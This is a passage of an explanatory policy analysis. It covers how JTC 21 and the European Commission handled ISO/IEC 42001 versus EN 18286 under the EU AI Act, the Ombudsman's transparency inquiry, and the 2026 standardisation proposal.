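In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority in JTC 21 and defended this as "a functional feature" of highly technical work. In February 2026, however, it told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It based this on a March 2025 questionnaire run by a JTC 21 task group that the European Trade Union Confederation leads.

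The two counts may differ less than they seem to, because someone who advises companies for a living could be a "consultant" on one list and an "independent" on the other. The Commission didn't say how many experts answered, and the results are on an internal platform, so it is hard to know which count to trust. A cautious estimate is that industry has around half the experts and considerably more than half the resources.

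Control of the working group that wrote the quality management standard was also mixed. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes it, but JTC 21's editor on quality management was a Microsoft employee who also edited ISO/IEC 42001 at SC 42. JTC 21 still produced a separate European standard, EN 18286. If large American companies wanted ISO/IEC 42001 instead, as one of Corporate Europe Observatory's anonymous sources said, they didn't have enough control to get it.

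### What the consumer groups and the Ombudsman wanted

The main consumer groups didn't reject international standards. ANEC and BEUC, which represent European consumers, asked in *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’* (2024) for the Commission to have the right to decide, in each request, whether standards should be drafted only in the European system or together with ISO and IEC. Under their proposal, Europe could still adopt ISO texts after reviewing and, if necessary, revising them.

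ANEC and BEUC also wanted conditions on letting ISO and IEC lead the work. For example, they wanted the European groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment to have an automatic seat on the international committee. These groups have a right to take part in European standard-setting but no automatic access to ISO, so moving the drafting there leaves them without a guaranteed seat. This objection is more precise than the charge that Big Tech controls the process, and it would hold even if every company at SC 42 acted in good faith.

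In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients. It suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that this requirement would shut out the companies that provide AI systems.

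In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors JTC 21. She still wanted to know what the Commission could do about the lack of public access to agendas, minutes and membership.

The European Ombudsman issued her decision on 25 November and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve more of civil society. She also encouraged it to press those bodies for more openness and made a series of suggestions. The inquiry was about the Commission's conduct, so it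 did not decide whether large companies have too much influence in JTC 21 or at ISO.

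## Why did European standard-setters not accept ISO/IEC 42001 as sufficient?

The Commission says that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match those of the AI Act. Three more specific objections underlie this: ISO/IEC 42001 uses a different idea of risk, it addresses organisations while the Act addresses products, and ISO texts often recommend what a harmonised standard has to require. The objection about risk is the strongest, and the one about recommendations hardly applies to ISO/IEC 42001, although a related complaint does.

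The differences are clearest when ISO/IEC 42001 is compared with EN 18286, the quality management standard that JTC 21 wrote instead. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) contains the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which may differ in places from the published version.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 (October 2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | "effect of uncertainty", positive or negative | Probability of harm combined with its severity |
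| Consequences that count | Those for the organisation, individuals and societies | Harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
| Scope | Boundaries that the organisation sets after considering its context and its stakeholders' requirements | A defined set of AI systems, with boundaries that reflect the law and each system's intended purpose |
| Requirement | A need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory" | A need or expectation that is "stated and obligatory" |
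| Purpose | Responsible use of AI in pursuit of the organisation's objectives | Compliance with the AI Act |

### Risk to whom?

ISO's often-quoted definition of risk, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", comes from ISO 31000, its general standard on risk management. ISO/IEC 42001 omits "on objectives" from its definition, but clause 6.1.2 requires the organisation to identify risks that "aid or prevent" achieving its AI objectives. Under ISO/IEC 42001's definition, an unexpectedly good result is also a risk.

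The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which excludes positive outcomes. In its January 2025 reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission wrote that ISO understands risk as organisational risk, not as risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also finds "fundamental differences" between managing risks to an organisation's objectives and managing risks to individuals.

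The Commission's description is too simple. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to assess potential consequences for individuals and societies, not just for itself, and to have a process for assessing the impact of its AI systems. A note also lets it use a definition of risk from another sector, such as the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing safety standards. That definition is almost the same as the Act's, so a careful company could run its ISO/IEC 42001 system on much the same idea of risk.

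The note allows a company to use the Guide 51 definition but doesn't require it, and the company still decides which risks are acceptable. An optional definition isn't enough, because a presumption of conformity applies to every company that follows the standard, including the least careful one. This seems decisive against citing ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, though it would not rule out a version that made the Guide 51 definition compulsory.

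### An organisation or a product?

Sebastian Hallensleben, chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO/IEC 42001 "refers to an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act refers to products". The JRC brief makes the same point and calls for standards that cover a product from the first idea to monitoring and modification after sale. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the intended use of AI systems, but it lets a company consider those systems in groups.

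But Article 17 of the Act also regulates the organisation, since it requires a quality management system, and EN 18286 is itself a process standard. A company could follow EN 18286 fully and still sell inaccurate software. Dealing with processes therefore can't be enough to disqualify ISO/IEC 42001 from this part of the Commission's request.

The remaining disagreement is over the purpose of the processes. The EN 18286 draft defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, and a note explains that this differs from ISO 9001, where quality includes customers' expectations. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation set its own AI objectives and doesn't set out the AI Act's requirements. A company can build the Act's duties into its ISO system, and many probably will, but an authority couldn't tell from the certificate alone whether it had done so.

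### Recommendations and open requirements

According to the JRC brief, documents that contain only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. That rules out ISO/IEC 23894 on its own, but not ISO/IEC 42001, whose main clauses set requirements for the organisation using "shall".

Many of the requirements in ISO/IEC 42001 are open, such as the one that leaves each organisation to set its own risk criteria. The JRC brief warns against requirements that are "overly abstract or open", because a provider can't tell what would satisfy them and an assessor can't verify the result.

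European standards also have to leave some decisions to providers. The brief accepts that it may be impossible to prescribe accuracy thresholds or human oversight measures for every high-risk AI system. The EN 18286 draft lets providers meet the Act's essential requirements through cited harmonised standards, other standards or a solution they developed themselves. The difference from ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore one of degree, but it matters for duties such as reporting serious incidents, which a provider must carry out even if its own risk assessment finds them unnecessary.

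### A CV-screening company with an ISO certificate

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and an accredited body has certified the company's AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers the team that builds the software. The Act's high-risk duties will apply to this product from 2 December 2027, and the company wants to know how much of the work needed to comply it has already done.

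| Duty | What the company already has | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9: identify risks | A repeatable risk assessment that considers consequences for individuals | Analyse this product's foreseeable risks to applicants, including misuse, such as an employer automatically rejecting everyone below a certain score |
| Article 9: reduce risks | A treatment plan and management's approval of the risks that remain | Show that the remaining risks are acceptable in terms of harm to applicants |
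| Article 9: test | Testing procedures, if it chose the relevant controls | Test the software against suitable metrics and thresholds set in advance |
| Article 17: plan for compliance | A policy that commits it to meeting applicable requirements | Write a compliance strategy that covers conformity assessment and later changes to the software |
| Article 17: control design and data | Document control, plus any life-cycle and data controls it chose | Check these against the Act's detailed requirements and fill the gaps |
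| Article 17: act after sale | Monitoring, internal audits and corrective action | Set up post-market monitoring of this product and a procedure for reporting serious incidents to authorities |
| Article 17: assign people and resources | Defined responsibilities and competent staff | Add the new legal duties to existing roles |

The certificate helps most with the last row and least with testing. Suppose the software shortlists 30% of qualified men and 24% of qualified women, and the company's criteria allow a gap of up to ten percentage points. An ISO auditor would check that the company had set criteria, applied them and kept records, but would have little basis for rejecting the ten-point limit itself.

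Under Article 9 the company would have to defend that limit by explaining why a six-point gap is acceptable for the women who miss out, what it did to reduce the gap and how it tested the result. The CEN draft lists factors that affect the severity of a risk to fundamental rights, including how many people it affects, whether the harm is reversible and whether it falls on groups that are disproportionately at risk. The company's profit is not one of these factors. The factors don't produce a number, so the company would still have to make a judgement.

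Replacing ISO/IEC 42001 with EN 18286 would leave work to do on Article 9's risk management requirements. JTC 21 is writing a separate risk management standard, prEN 18228, which was still a draft in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

### The dispute in JTC 21

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory has published the fullest account of how JTC 21 dealt with ISO/IEC 42001. Much of the account relies on one unnamed expert, active in both SC 42 and JTC 21, who described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard.

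The same expert said that, as a compromise, JTC 21 would start its own project and go through the text line by line, departing from international standards only where it had to. The expert also said that ISO's definition of risk would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights", and that nobody at SC 42 had challenged this definition until the question came up in JTC 21.

Corporate Europe Observatory says the quality management work was delayed by more than a year, but gives no source for this figure. Some of its interviewees suspected that large companies were delaying JTC 21's work deliberately, to keep standard-setting at the global level. The report offers no direct evidence of this, and people who sincerely thought ISO/IEC 42001 was good enough would have caused the same delay by arguing for it.

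Other documents support parts of this account. Hallensleben spoke on the record about the poor fit between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act, but not about who pushed for the standard. The 2024 JRC brief confirms that JTC 21 often struggled to agree on new projects and their scope, and that this caused delays, but it doesn't link these problems to ISO/IEC 42001.

The EN 18286 draft also looks like the result of a line-by-line compromise. It takes many definitions from ISO's shared text for management system standards and marks each change, such as the deletion of "generally implied" from the definition of a requirement. An annex matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. This fits the expert's account of the compromise, but it doesn't show which companies wanted what.

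### EN 18286

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. Its full title is "Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes", and it applies to providers of any size in any sector. In the October 2025 draft, the provider has to:

- identify the legal requirements that apply to its AI systems and write a strategy for meeting them;
- adopt a quality policy, assign responsibilities and provide resources;
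- control each stage of a system's life, including design, data management, verification and validation;
- manage suppliers and changes to the system;
- monitor systems after sale, report serious incidents and correct failures;
- review how well the quality management system works.

The draft covers risks to the functioning of the quality management system, such as losing key staff, in one clause and risks from the AI product in another. ISO/IEC 42001 handles both in one process. An annex to the draft gives guidance on consulting people whose fundamental rights a system may affect.

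Much of this will be familiar to a company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001. According to CEN, providers don't need a separate quality management system and can build the requirements into their existing processes. *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), from BSI, the British national standards body, presents ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 as complementary. The first covers good AI governance across an organisation, and the second covers what the Act requires of providers of high-risk AI systems. BSI sells both standards, so it has a reason to recommend buying both, but its description is accurate.

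The Commission has cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, identifies the legal act as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and says it took effect on 14 October 2026. That was about three months after adoption, roughly the speed DIGITALEUROPE had asked for in 2024.

The citation's effect on Article 17 is less clear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a clearer route to showing conformity, "especially" with that article, and BSI advertises a presumption of conformity with the Act. But the European Commission, in its 2025 request for standards, describes the presumption as covering the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which do not include Article 17. On a strict reading, a provider that follows EN 18286 may get less formal protection for its quality management system than the publicity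 suggests. In practice, though, an authority would find it awkward to reject a system built on a standard that the Commission had assessed and cited for this purpose.

### ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard

CEN also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged in March 2026. BSI lists the British edition as *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2026). The "EN" in the title could easily mislead a buyer into thinking the standard is an equal alternative to EN 18286.

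The European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 has no special legal effect under the Act. A standards catalogue links EN 18286 to the AI Act and to both of the Commission's requests, but its entry for the European draft of ISO/IEC 42001 lists no EU law. A company can use the adopted text as evidence of how it works, just as it could use the ISO original, but doing so doesn't give the company a presumption of conformity.

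This also shows that European procedure wasn't the obstacle, because the European Commission could have cited the adopted text if it had judged the content adequate.

### The October 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the EU's 2012 standardisation law. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), it would allow wider use of outside technical specifications under defined conditions, and other standards organisations could contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. It would also clarify when the Commission can use common specifications as a fallback. The Commission expects the changes together to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

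Companies could also use interim outputs to support their claims of conformity. This resembles the "modular approach" that DIGITALEUROPE suggested in 2025, and it would have been useful while the AI Act's standards were late.

The proposal would probably change little for ISO/IEC 42001. CEN can already adopt ISO texts, and an easier route to adoption wouldn't change the standard's definition of risk, which doesn't match the Act's. Groups outside the ISO and CEN system have more to gain. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, and expected open-source organisations to benefit significantly.

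Small-business groups were more critical. SMEunited, which represents small firms, warned in a press release, published as EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that the proposal could reduce their role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation. It then joined Small Business Standards (SBS) and the European Builders Confederation in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December. The groups supported the proposal's objectives but wanted stronger representation for small firms. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to approve the regulation.
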